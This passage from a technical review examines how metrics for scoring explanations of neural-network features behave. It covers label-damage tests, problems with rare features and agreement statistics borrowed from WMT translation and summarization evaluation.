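Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat". Only IoU ranks the correct explanation, "pet", above all the others, but its ranking of the wrong explanations still depends on the pictures. If the set had one wild animal instead of three, "animal" would have an IoU of 0.75 and rank above "dog".

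### Missing labels and extra labels

The two tests generalise this example. Each starts from the correct concept vector **c**, made of ones and zeros, and damages it at random. The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting about half of the ones:

$$c_i^- = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 0.5\end{cases}$$

The extra-labels test imitates an explanation that is too broad. It keeps all the ones and turns enough zeros into ones to double their expected number. With |**c**| as the number of ones,

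$$c_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i = 1\\ 1 & \text{with probability } \dfrac{|\mathbf{c}|}{n-|\mathbf{c}|} \text{ if } c_i = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The damaged vector should get a lower score than the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and count the share of neurons for which the score falls by more than 0.001:

$$\text{decrease accuracy} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\mathbb{1}\big[\,s_M(\mathbf{a}_k,\mathbf{c}_k^{\pm}) - s_M(\mathbf{a}_k,\mathbf{c}_k) < -0.001\,\big]$$

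Here *K* is the set of neurons. A metric passes if the share is above 90% in both tests.

These two kinds of damage, missing labels and extra labels, match many of the errors in real explanations. Labels are missing when an explanation gives only one of a polysemantic feature's meanings. An explanation that leaves out a necessary context, such as "bird" for a feature that fires only on flying birds, has extra labels.

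The researchers ran the tests on eight groups of real units. These included output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, neurons trained to detect named attributes of birds, and two GPT-2 models' output neurons for the 500 most common tokens. They also simulated neurons that match a concept exactly, with activation frequencies from about one input in two to one in 10,000. The table gives the results on real units for 14 of the 18 metrics.

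| Metric | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails on broad explanations |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails on broad explanations |
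| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails on broad explanations |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails on broad explanations |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails on narrow explanations |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails on narrow explanations |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails on narrow explanations |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails on both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails on both |

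F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision from FADE's purity score, except that inputs are ranked by the concept vector instead of the activations. "Inverse" versions swap the two vectors, so the activations predict the concept. Cosine similarity is the Pearson correlation without subtracting the averages.

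F1 and IoU, two of the metrics that passed on average, did poorly on the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes. When labels were removed, their scores fell in only 57% of cases, far below the pass mark. Pearson correlation still fell in 99% of cases.

These results apply to scores in current use. When a detection test has equal numbers of active and silent passages, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which fails on broad explanations. The detection score of van der Ben and colleagues uses two of the choices that failed, AUC and top-and-random sampling. *Semantic Regexes* acknowledges the weakness in scores of this kind, noting that "ideal or slightly broad descriptions score high". *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a further problem with top-and-random samples, which contain structural cues that can earn points without the explanation.

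Generation-based scores are lenient in the opposite direction, toward narrow explanations, and Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to the concept vector **c**. A control photograph is labelled zero in **c** even if it happens to show the concept, so **c** is missing some positive labels. Researchers who generate their test inputs therefore choose formulas that missing labels hardly affect, and those formulas hardly penalise narrow explanations either.

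Combining metrics can make the two weaknesses offset each other. Oikarinen and colleagues took harmonic means of pairs of metrics and found that AUC combined with inverse AUC passed both tests on the simulated neurons. Recall combined with AUC still failed because both metrics penalize broad explanations too little. Huang and colleagues had already used a harmonic mean, the F1 score, for language-model neurons, measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text. They found that explanations with very high top-and-random correlations could have rather low F1 scores.

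### Why rare features cause the failures

Most of the failing metrics do well on common concepts. Balanced accuracy, AUC and top-and-random correlation all passed the extra-labels test on neurons for bird attributes, which each appear in at least 5% of the pictures. On a set made up mostly of neurons for ImageNet classes, which each appear in about 0.1% of the pictures, their scores fell in only 24%, 30% and 45% of cases, respectively.

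The arithmetic for an ideal neuron explains this. Suppose that the neuron fires on a share γ of inputs and the explanation is exactly right. Doubling the labels adds false alarms equal to a share γ of all inputs, spread over the silent share 1 − γ. The false-alarm rate is therefore γ/(1 − γ), and balanced accuracy falls by half of that:

$$\Delta s = -\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

This goes to zero as the neuron gets rarer. Precision drops from 1 to ½ however rare the neuron is, so F1 falls by a third. Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations match these formulas.

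| Neuron fires on | Fall in balanced accuracy | Fall in top-and-random Pearson | Fall in Pearson | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.148 | 0.333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.147 | 0.334 |

Balanced accuracy falls in every row, and it would pass the extra-labels test on the ImageNet neurons if the threshold were 0.0001 instead of 0.001. But scores on a detection test with 200 passages can only change in steps of 0.005, so a fall of 0.0005, a tenth of one answer, is too small for such a test to measure.

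A scorer can have high balanced accuracy but very low precision when a feature is rare. For example, suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 10,000, and a scorer given the explanation accepts 90% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. In a million passages of natural text, the feature is active in 100, and the scorer accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995. The feature is therefore active in only 90 of the 50,085 accepted passages, a precision of about 0.2%.

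To reach a precision of 50%, the scorer would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of silent passages to 0.009%, which would raise balanced accuracy only from 0.925 to 0.95. Even if the scorer rejects all of 100 random silent passages, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3% (the usual 95% confidence limit), which would give a precision of 0.3%.

A uniform sample contains few activations of a rare feature, which led OpenAI to use top-and-random sampling. The same problem limits the obvious remedy of combining a uniform sample with a metric that passes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) scores some features that are far rarer, down to six activations in ten million tokens. A feature at that limit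 fires about 22 times in the paper's sample of about 37 million tokens. Each feature's detection test uses five activating texts and five random ones.

One can also oversample the active passages and then weight each passage by how common its kind is in natural text. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that top-and-random sampling with a proper correction need not fail the extra-labels test. The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate very noisy. In the example above, with 100 active and 100 silent passages, the estimated precision is 100% if the scorer has no false alarms and below 1% if it has one.

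A better method would sample more heavily from the silent passages most likely to cause false alarms, and record each one's probability of being chosen. This is called importance sampling. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies it to human ratings of vision neurons. Together with the paper's other savings, it cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720, so human raters don't have to be limited to the strongest activations.

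The label tests use correct labels, but when a language model supplies the concept vector, some of the false alarms are the model's own errors. If the model wrongly accepts 5% of random passages, even a perfect explanation of the one-in-10,000 feature would have a precision of 0.2%. Low precision in natural text can therefore come from a broad explanation or from scoring errors, and for rare features even a very low error rate is enough to cause it.

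### Picking the right explanation from a list

The label tests check only whether a score falls when someone damages the right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which a metric has to separate right explanations from real alternatives. A layer with 1,000 output neurons and 1,000 class names has a million pairs of neuron and explanation, of which 1,000 are correct. They score every pair, rank them all together, and compute the ranking's AUPRC. This "meta-AUPRC" is 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random scores. Because the ranking pools all the neurons, a metric also gets a lower meta-AUPRC if its scores are not comparable across neurons.

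Pearson correlation had the highest average score over ten set-ups, at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841 and F1 at 0.814. AUC averaged 0.765 and recall 0.672. With top-and-random sampling, Pearson correlation scored 0.661, so the sampling alone lowered its score by more than 0.2. Spearman correlation, which replaces activations with their ranks, scored 0.085. Nearly all inputs neither activate a given neuron nor contain its concept, and ranking gives the small, meaningless differences among these inputs as much weight as the real activations. According to the survey by Oikarinen and colleagues, Anthropic's two large studies of SAE features used Spearman correlation with top-and-random sampling, a combination that averaged 0.342.

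The outcome depends heavily on which wrong explanations are in the list. With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, recall and most other metrics had a meta-AUPRC of 0.999. No class contains another, so none of the wrong explanations was too broad. The researchers then added 400 neurons for broader categories, along with the names of those categories. Recall, top-and-random correlation and ordinary Pearson correlation would all have passed a test with only unrelated wrong explanations, but with the broader categories included, recall fell to 0.083 and top-and-random correlation fell from 0.999 to 0.437, while Pearson correlation fell only to 0.940.

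The source of the concept vector matters too. Some set-ups replaced the correct labels with labels from a model that matches images with text. On the list with broader categories, this lowered Pearson correlation's result from 0.940 to 0.703, and AUPRC did best with 0.751. In practice, explanation scores nearly always rely on labels from a model.

### How far output neurons can stand in for hidden ones

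Oikarinen and colleagues say that a reliable metric must pass the label tests, but that passing does not guarantee reliability. In their own results, cosine similarity passes but is still unsafe. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons does not change what the neurons respond to, yet it lowered the meta-AUPRC of cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04 and left every other metric unchanged. They therefore recommend Pearson correlation instead.

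Because of how F1 is calculated, it can favor an explanation that covers every passage over a more informative one when a feature fires often. Suppose a feature fires on 40 of 100 passages, and an explanation covers 20 passages, 16 of them active. The explanation's F1 is 0.53, while the explanation "any text" covers all 100 passages and gets 0.57. This can't happen with a rare feature unless the first explanation is nearly worthless, but dictionaries also contain features that fire very often. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently firing features supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. Pearson correlation handles this case correctly. It gives the first explanation 0.41, and a prediction that never varies, such as "any text", can't correlate with anything.

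The larger doubt is whether output neurons are representative of hidden features. Training ties each output neuron to one labelled concept, but a hidden feature may respond to several things or to something that has no name. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares its descriptions of vision neurons with the correct labels in the final layer. The neurons in the layer before that have no correct labels, so it has to use a measure of how strongly they respond instead.

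The label tests include two groups of hidden neurons that had no known explanations. For each neuron, Oikarinen and colleagues treated the class name with the highest IoU with the neuron's top 0.5% of activations as correct. This favors IoU and F1, so the near-perfect results of these two scores on those neurons are weak evidence. In the language tests, the known explanations are all single common tokens, which are much simpler than an explanation like "citrus fruit as an ingredient in a recipe".

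This matters less for the failures on rare features, which follow from the formulas and would occur with any feature of the same frequency. The failures also persist, although less severely, when the extra labels come from a real broader category instead of being chosen at random. For the ImageNet class neurons, balanced accuracy fell in 0% of cases with random extra labels and in 65% with real categories, which can be many times larger than the class itself. The ranking of the metrics that pass is less certain. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, and that readers should not rely too strongly on the meta-AUPRC figures.

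### Features made to order

Researchers can build units with known explanations instead of looking for them. The most realistic attempts so far use features that have no meaning in words. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from a known set of features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as features in language models seem to. Researchers can train SAEs on these activations and measure how well the SAEs recover the known features.

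*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a version with 16,384 planted features to audit the measures in SAEBench. It compared each measure with the true quality of 35 SAEs, using some deliberately ruined SAEs and a perfect one as controls. It found that one measure, spurious correlation removal, can be negatively correlated with true quality at some settings. Explanation scores need this kind of check, but Chanin had to leave them out. A planted feature is a random direction that fires at random, so there is no text for an explainer to read and no correct explanation to find.

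Other test beds have the same gap. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a network whose true internal vectors are known by construction, and uses it to compare SAEs with transcoders, which imitate a layer's whole computation. The transcoders' vectors had a 53% higher cosine similarity to the true ones, but the comparison involves no explanations in words. *InterpBench* (2024) provides small networks with known circuits but states that it is not suitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions. Experts' accounts of circuits in real models could serve as known answers, though *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that apparent agreement with them can hide deeper problems.

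*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions with known descriptions, most of them operations on numbers or strings. The functions most like neural network features are 140 artificial neurons that each respond to one subject. A language model, Vicuna-13B, receives a word and the neuron's hidden subject, and the neuron's activation is the probability the model gives to the answer that the two are related. For a neuron about road transport, "car" gives 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "airplane" 0.001. Another 60 neurons respond to either of two subjects, as a polysemantic neuron might. To check the 140 single-subject neurons, people listed ten related words for each subject. The neurons' activations averaged 0.85 on those words and 0.08 on words listed for other subjects.

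Schwettmann and colleagues needed a way to score descriptions for FIND, their benchmark for testing explainers. Their scorer reads a description and three candidates, one that fits the true function and two taken from other functions of the same type, and picks the one that matches. It does this for ten sets of candidates, and guessing would be right a third of the time. They first tested the scorer on the correct descriptions, and a version of Vicuna trained for the task made fewer errors than GPT-4. Few explanation scores get this basic check. A GPT-4 agent that chose its own test words scored 0.56 on the subject neurons, and 0.89 when it started from a list that included two related words.

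Known answers also show where this score is lenient. Some functions have an exception, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. Two of the ten test items come from the exception, so a description that leaves it out can still score 0.8. The wrong candidates come from other functions, so an overly broad description loses points only if it happens to fit one of them. For the string functions, the agent also wrote program code, which Schwettmann and colleagues ran against the true function. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 and its code 0.23. They attribute the gap to more lenient scoring of vague or slightly wrong descriptions, though some of it may come from errors in the code.

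## Measuring agreement with human judgement: methods from translation and summarization

Hidden features rarely have a known correct explanation, so researchers usually have to check a score against people's ratings. They also have to decide how to measure agreement and which explanations to compare with which, and these decisions can change the result completely. Machine translation researchers have argued about both for almost two decades, mostly around the yearly metrics contest at WMT.

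### The WMT metrics task

The contest uses translations from WMT's main competition, where research groups and companies enter systems that all translate the same source texts. People rate these translations. Developers of metrics get the source texts and translations without the ratings, and return a score for each translation. The organisers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with the ratings.

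*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with translations from about 20 systems for each pair. The unit of text is the segment, which used to be a sentence and is now a longer passage. For 14 of the pairs, raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". For the other two, the organisers used a protocol called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which calculates the score from the marked errors by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one. Raters worked only on the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently, since near-identical translations do little to show which systems are better.

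In the 2026 edition of WMT, raters saw three systems' translations together before scoring them from 0 to 100. WMT (2026) calls these ratings contrastive and ranks metrics by their correlation with the human scores, both for single segments and for whole systems.

### From Pearson correlation to soft pairwise accuracy

For many years, WMT measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, the formula behind the simulation score. Here it compares people's ratings with the metric's scores, and it depends on the size of the differences as well as the order. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The Kendall correlation looks at every pair of items. If *C* is the number of pairs that people and the metric put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

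$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad \text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+D} = \frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

A metric that guesses would have a Kendall correlation of about 0 and a pairwise accuracy of about 0.5.

These statistics can give completely different results on the same data. Suppose five explainers each write explanations for many features, and one of the explainers is broken. Their average ratings and scores are as follows.

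| Explainer | People's average rating | Metric's average score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| R | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Broken | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The metric ranks the four working explainers in the reverse of the human order. Yet the Pearson correlation is 0.98, because the broken explainer is so far from the other four that a straight line fits all five points well. Without the broken explainer, the Pearson correlation is −1. For all five explainers, the Spearman correlation is 0, the Kendall correlation is −0.2, and the pairwise accuracy is 0.4.

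*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found this problem in WMT's results, where system-level correlations were highly sensitive to outliers and often led to false confidence in a metric. From 2021 to 2023, WMT used pairwise accuracy for whole systems, which limits the effect of an outlier but doesn't remove it. In the example above, all four correct pairs involve the broken explainer. Anyone who includes a deliberately bad explainer as a control should therefore also report the agreement without it.

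Pairwise accuracy has a weakness of its own, which is that it treats a clear difference between two systems and a negligible one alike. Since 2024, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), proposed by Thompson and colleagues, which takes account of how certain each difference is. For every pair of systems, one runs a permutation test. For each segment, the test swaps the two systems' scores with probability one half, then recalculates the difference between their averages. After many repetitions, the *p*-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. It is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 0.5 if the two are about equal, and near 1 if the first is clearly worse. The test is run once on people's ratings and once on the metric's scores, and for *N* systems

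$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\big|p^{\text{people}}_{ij}-p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

Suppose people's ratings give *p* = 0.48 for a pair and the metric gives 0.52. Pairwise accuracy counts the pair as wrong, but SPA gives it 0.96 because both values indicate practically no difference. If people's ratings give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.40, pairwise accuracy counts the pair as right, but SPA gives it only 0.62.

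When Lavie and colleagues computed both statistics on the 2025 data, the two rankings of metrics were very similar, but SPA separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups and pairwise accuracy into 10. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, object that a *p*-value doesn't measure the size of a difference and isn't a calibrated probability, so they consider SPA a heuristic. The *p*-values also depend on the sample size, so with enough segments, even a trivial difference between two systems gets a *p*-value near 0 or 1.

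### Single explanations, features and whole explainers

Researchers can compute all of these statistics at the segment level or the system level. In translation, segment-level agreement uses the scores of individual translations, and system-level agreement uses each system's average score over many segments. For feature explanations, a feature corresponds to a segment, an explanation to a translation, and an explainer to a translation system. Researchers can also treat a dictionary as the system when they compare average scores, but two dictionaries don't share the same features, whereas translation systems all work on the same segments.

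The next example has three features, each with one explanation from explainer A and one from explainer B.

| Feature | People rate A | People rate B | Metric scores A | Metric scores B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Over all six explanations, the Pearson correlation between ratings and scores is 0.92. But for every feature, people prefer A's explanation and the metric gives B's the higher score. How well the metric does depends on what it is used for.

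| Use of the score | What one compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an explanation | A and B on the same feature | wrong three times out of three |
| Ranking features | one explainer's explanations of the three features | correlation of 1.00 |
| Comparing explainers | the averages of A and B | wrong (people 0.60 and 0.50, metric 0.55 and 0.65) |

The pooled correlation is high because the ratings and scores vary much more between features than between the two explanations of each feature. Differences between features account for 96% of the variance in both the ratings and the scores. The scores have a correlation of 1 with the ratings across features and −1 within each feature, so the pooled correlation is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−1) = 0.92.

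Real data could easily look like this. Some features have a simple pattern that any competent explainer will find, and others are too hard for any explainer to describe well. Two competent explainers may also write nearly equivalent texts about the same feature. A high pooled correlation would then mostly show that the metric separates easy features from hard ones.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) gives an example from English–German translation at WMT 2024. One control metric used only the source text and another used only the reference translation, so each gave all translations of a segment the same score. Their pooled Pearson correlations with human ratings were still 0.26 and 0.25, which ranked them 13th and 15th out of 26 metrics, ahead of BLEU at 0.15. The two metrics could partly predict which segments would be translated well, and this raised their pooled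 correlations.

The usual remedy is to group the data before measuring agreement. Grouping by item compares only translations of the same segment, or explanations of the same feature, so it suits choosing between them. Grouping by system compares one system's translations of different segments, which corresponds to ranking features. WMT's segment-level ranking in 2024 and 2025 grouped by item.

A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other. These are some of the 2025 results, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The two columns use different statistics, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

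| Metric | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted for a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, based on the reasoning model o3 | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, prompted for a score | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1, which compares word meanings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF, which counts shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

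GPT-4.1 scored highest for whole systems but ranked in only the 18th group for single segments, where YiSi-1 came first. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) reports a similar reversal on data from 2022. A metric that prompts GPT-4 ordered 89.8% of system pairs correctly, compared with 85.0% for MetricX-XXL, a model trained on human ratings. On single segments, MetricX-XXL scored 58.8% and the GPT-4 metric 55.6%.

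A metric can score individual segments poorly but still rank systems well, because its random errors largely cancel when the scores are averaged. Errors that consistently favour one system remain after averaging, so even a metric that is good on segments can rank the wrong system first. COMET-22 may have this problem, as its system-level result rose to 0.770 when the organisers left out translation systems optimised for metrics. Lavie and colleagues couldn't fully explain why older methods such as chrF did so well in 2025, but they suggest that harder texts and fewer, longer segments may have contributed.

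Disagreement between raters also limits how high segment-level correlations can go. Tan and Monz cite Kendall correlations of 0.2 to 0.45 between raters on high-quality MQM data. Without ties, two raters would order only 60% to 73% of pairs the same way. If raters of feature explanations agree no better, a score's modest results in choosing between explanations may be due as much to inconsistent ratings as to the score itself.

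### Ties and the size of a difference

Raters often give two translations of a segment the same rating, especially when neither has an error. Several variants of the Kendall correlation treat these ties differently, and Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed in *Ties Matter* that some variants can be gamed. For example, if a variant leaves out all pairs to which the metric gives equal scores, a metric could tie the pairs that are hard to rank and be judged only on the easy ones.

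They proposed a pairwise accuracy that counts a tie as correct if people's ratings are also tied:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{eq}} = \frac{C + T}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where *T* is the number of pairs tied in both lists. This alone would be unfair to metrics with continuous scores, which almost never give exact ties. Suppose that people tied four out of ten pairs, and such a metric ordered the other six correctly. It would get only 0.6. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats score differences below a threshold as ties and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. If the metric's four smallest differences are on the pairs that people tied, its accuracy becomes 1.0.

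WMT used this statistic for segments in 2024 and 2025. Its values are hard to interpret without knowing how often people's ratings were tied. On the 2024 English–German data, the two control metrics that gave every translation of a segment the same score got 0.429, because people had tied 42.9% of the pairs. The best metric got 0.542. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) avoids segment-level accuracy because later research found tie calibration unreliable.

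Explanation scores need a statistic that accounts for ties because many of them, like SAEBench's detection score, can take only a few values, so two explanations of the same feature will often get the same score. A statistic that ignores ties would hide how often the score fails to distinguish between explanations.

Even with ties handled well, accuracy ignores how much better one translation is than another. Pearson correlation within each segment would account for this, but it is unreliable for small groups. If all translations of a segment are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that translation's score becomes an extreme outlier. The problem is worse for explanations, since a feature may have only two candidates. The correlation is then always 1 or −1, or undefined if the candidates tie on either the human or the automated score.

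Dilanni and Deutsch propose a different solution, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For each pair of translations of the same segment, they calculate the difference in human rating and the difference in metric score. They include each pair in both directions, so the result doesn't depend on which translation comes first. They then pool the differences from all segments and calculate one Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences.

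Dilanni and Deutsch also prove that an ordinary Pearson correlation is equal to the Pearson correlation of all pairwise differences. The pooled correlation of 0.92 in the example above therefore depends on 15 pairs of explanations, and in 12 of them the two explanations are for different features. PDP leaves out those 12 pairs and gives −1. It also gives 0 to the two control metrics that were not given the translations.

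Dilanni and Deutsch also treated two extra rounds of human ratings from 2023 as if they were metrics. These should agree with the original ratings better than any automatic metric does. For English–German, they ranked first and second under PDP, but only fifth and eighth under accuracy with tie calibration. When Dilanni and Deutsch built an ideal detector for each type of translation error, the detectors' rankings depended more on how severe the errors were under PDP, and more on how frequent they were under accuracy. PDP is still a Pearson correlation, so a single extreme score can distort it.

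### How precise the estimates are

Summarization researchers have measured how uncertain such results can be. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021), one of the main datasets, contains human ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. A system-level correlation has only 16 points, one per system, even though there are 1,600 summaries. By the standard formula, a Pearson correlation of 0.6 between 16 pairs of averages has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.84. With only five explainers, even an observed correlation of 0.9 has an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

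In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the existing data with replacement and recalculating the correlation each time. Resampling only the articles shows how much the result might change with other articles. Resampling both articles and systems shows whether it would also hold for other systems. Their confidence intervals were rather wide, and many metrics showed no statistically significant improvement over the much older ROUGE. For feature explanations, one would resample both features and explainers. Resampling individual explanations would treat two explanations of the same feature as independent, although the feature is equally easy or hard to explain in both cases.

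The 2021 paper also introduced a permutation test for comparing two metrics. WMT used this test in 2025 for its segment-level ranking. The organisers go down the list from the best metric and begin a new group when a metric differs significantly from one already in the current group. Lavie and colleagues warn that this procedure can put two statistically indistinguishable metrics in different groups.

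In a second paper, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found two mismatches between how researchers validated metrics and how they used them. Researchers usually report a system's average score on the whole test set, but the validation studies averaged the metric's scores only over the few articles that people had rated. Scoring the remaining articles takes little effort and makes the estimated correlation more precise by removing some of the noise from the system averages. The validation studies also compared systems of very different quality, whereas researchers mostly compare similar ones. When Deutsch and colleagues included only pairs of systems with similar ROUGE scores, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near 0.

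The first mismatch is easy to avoid for explanations. If people rate explanations of 50 features but the published comparison averages the metric over 1,000, the validation should also average it over all 1,000.

### How the choice of systems favours some metrics

A translation can be poor in adequacy, which is how well it conveys the meaning of the source, or in fluency, which is how natural and grammatical it is. Since MQM raters label the type of each error, Shayegh and colleagues calculated separate adequacy and fluency ratings on five datasets from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better in adequacy and the other in fluency. On those pairs, the overall MQM rating agreed with the adequacy rating 86% of the time.

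Adequacy dominated partly because the systems differed more in it. The overall rating is roughly the sum of adequacy and fluency, so whichever varies more between systems has more influence on their order. The average variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. Some of this gap may come from how heavily MQM penalises adequacy errors, and some from which systems took part. To separate these causes, Shayegh and colleagues compared the variation between systems with the variation within them. A heavier penalty increases both by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ratio. All five datasets still leaned toward adequacy, which means the choice of systems was partly responsible.

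They then built artificial systems to balance adequacy and fluency. The first used the most adequate available translation of each segment, the second used the next most adequate, and so on. They built another series in the same way for fluency. With the original systems, CometKiwi 22 XXL had the highest pairwise accuracy of 13 metrics, at 0.889, and their own version of MetricX came seventh, at 0.862. When they tested the same metrics on the balanced set, MetricX came third, at 0.833, and CometKiwi fell to seventh, at 0.805.

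Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, criticise the artificial systems as unrepresentative. They keep the real systems but give them different weights. Their balance parameter is adequacy's share of the two weighted variances,

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{adequacy}}+\sigma^2_{\text{fluency}}}$$

and an algorithm finds the most even weights that produce a chosen value of β. For Chinese–English in 2023, the order of several popular metrics changed repeatedly as β varied. For English–German in 2024, it hardly changed at all. Shayegh and Kazemi don't claim that any one value is correct, since nobody knows how the full population of translation systems is distributed. They also found that removing systems at random can change the ranking of metrics, and that the balance between adequacy and fluency isn't the main cause of this instability.

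Feature explanations can similarly be too broad, which detection scores hardly penalise, or too narrow, which generation-based scores hardly penalise. Suppose that people's ratings reflect both errors, but the explainers in a validation study differ mainly in how often their explanations are too narrow. Detection scores would then agree well with people's ratings, and generation-based scores would agree poorly. If the explainers differed mainly in how often their explanations were too broad, the opposite could happen. A validation study should therefore report how much its explanations vary in each respect, or at least how often each error occurs.

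### Using a metric to save human ratings

The methods so far all test whether a metric can replace human raters. Gao and colleagues instead ask how many human ratings a metric can save when people still rate part of the sample, using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose that one wants to compare explainers A and B on 1,000 features. People rate both explanations for only *L* = 100 of the features, and the metric scores both for all 1,000, including the *U* = 900 that people didn't rate. Let Δ*h* be people's rating of A minus their rating of B on a feature, and Δ*m* the same difference in the metric's scores. The estimated advantage of A is

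$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}}\Delta m \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\big(\Delta h-\lambda\,\Delta m\big)$$

The second sum corrects the metric's bias, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets. For example, with λ = 1, the metric might score A 0.03 below B on the unrated features and 0.02 below B on the rated ones, while people rate A 0.04 above B on the rated ones. The correction is then 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the estimate is −0.03 + 0.06 = 0.03 in favour of A, even though the metric scored B higher on both sets. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased if the rated features are a random sample.

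With the best λ, the metric reduces the variance of the estimate by a share of

$$\frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2$$

where *r* is the Pearson correlation between Δ*h* and Δ*m*. If *r* is 0.6, the reduction in this example is 0.9 × 0.36, or about 32%. If *r* is 0.3, it is only about 8%. When there are far more unrated than rated features, the share is close to *r*². Gao and colleagues average *r*² over all pairs of systems to get the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR). A value of 0.4 means that one needs about 40% fewer human ratings for the same precision.

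Since *r* is squared, PPSR doesn't measure agreement. A metric that tends to score the worse explanation higher can save as many ratings as one that tends to score the better explanation higher, because the rated features show the direction of its error. Such a metric would be harmful on its own, so a high PPSR doesn't justify using a score without human ratings. Most research on feature explanations uses scores this way.

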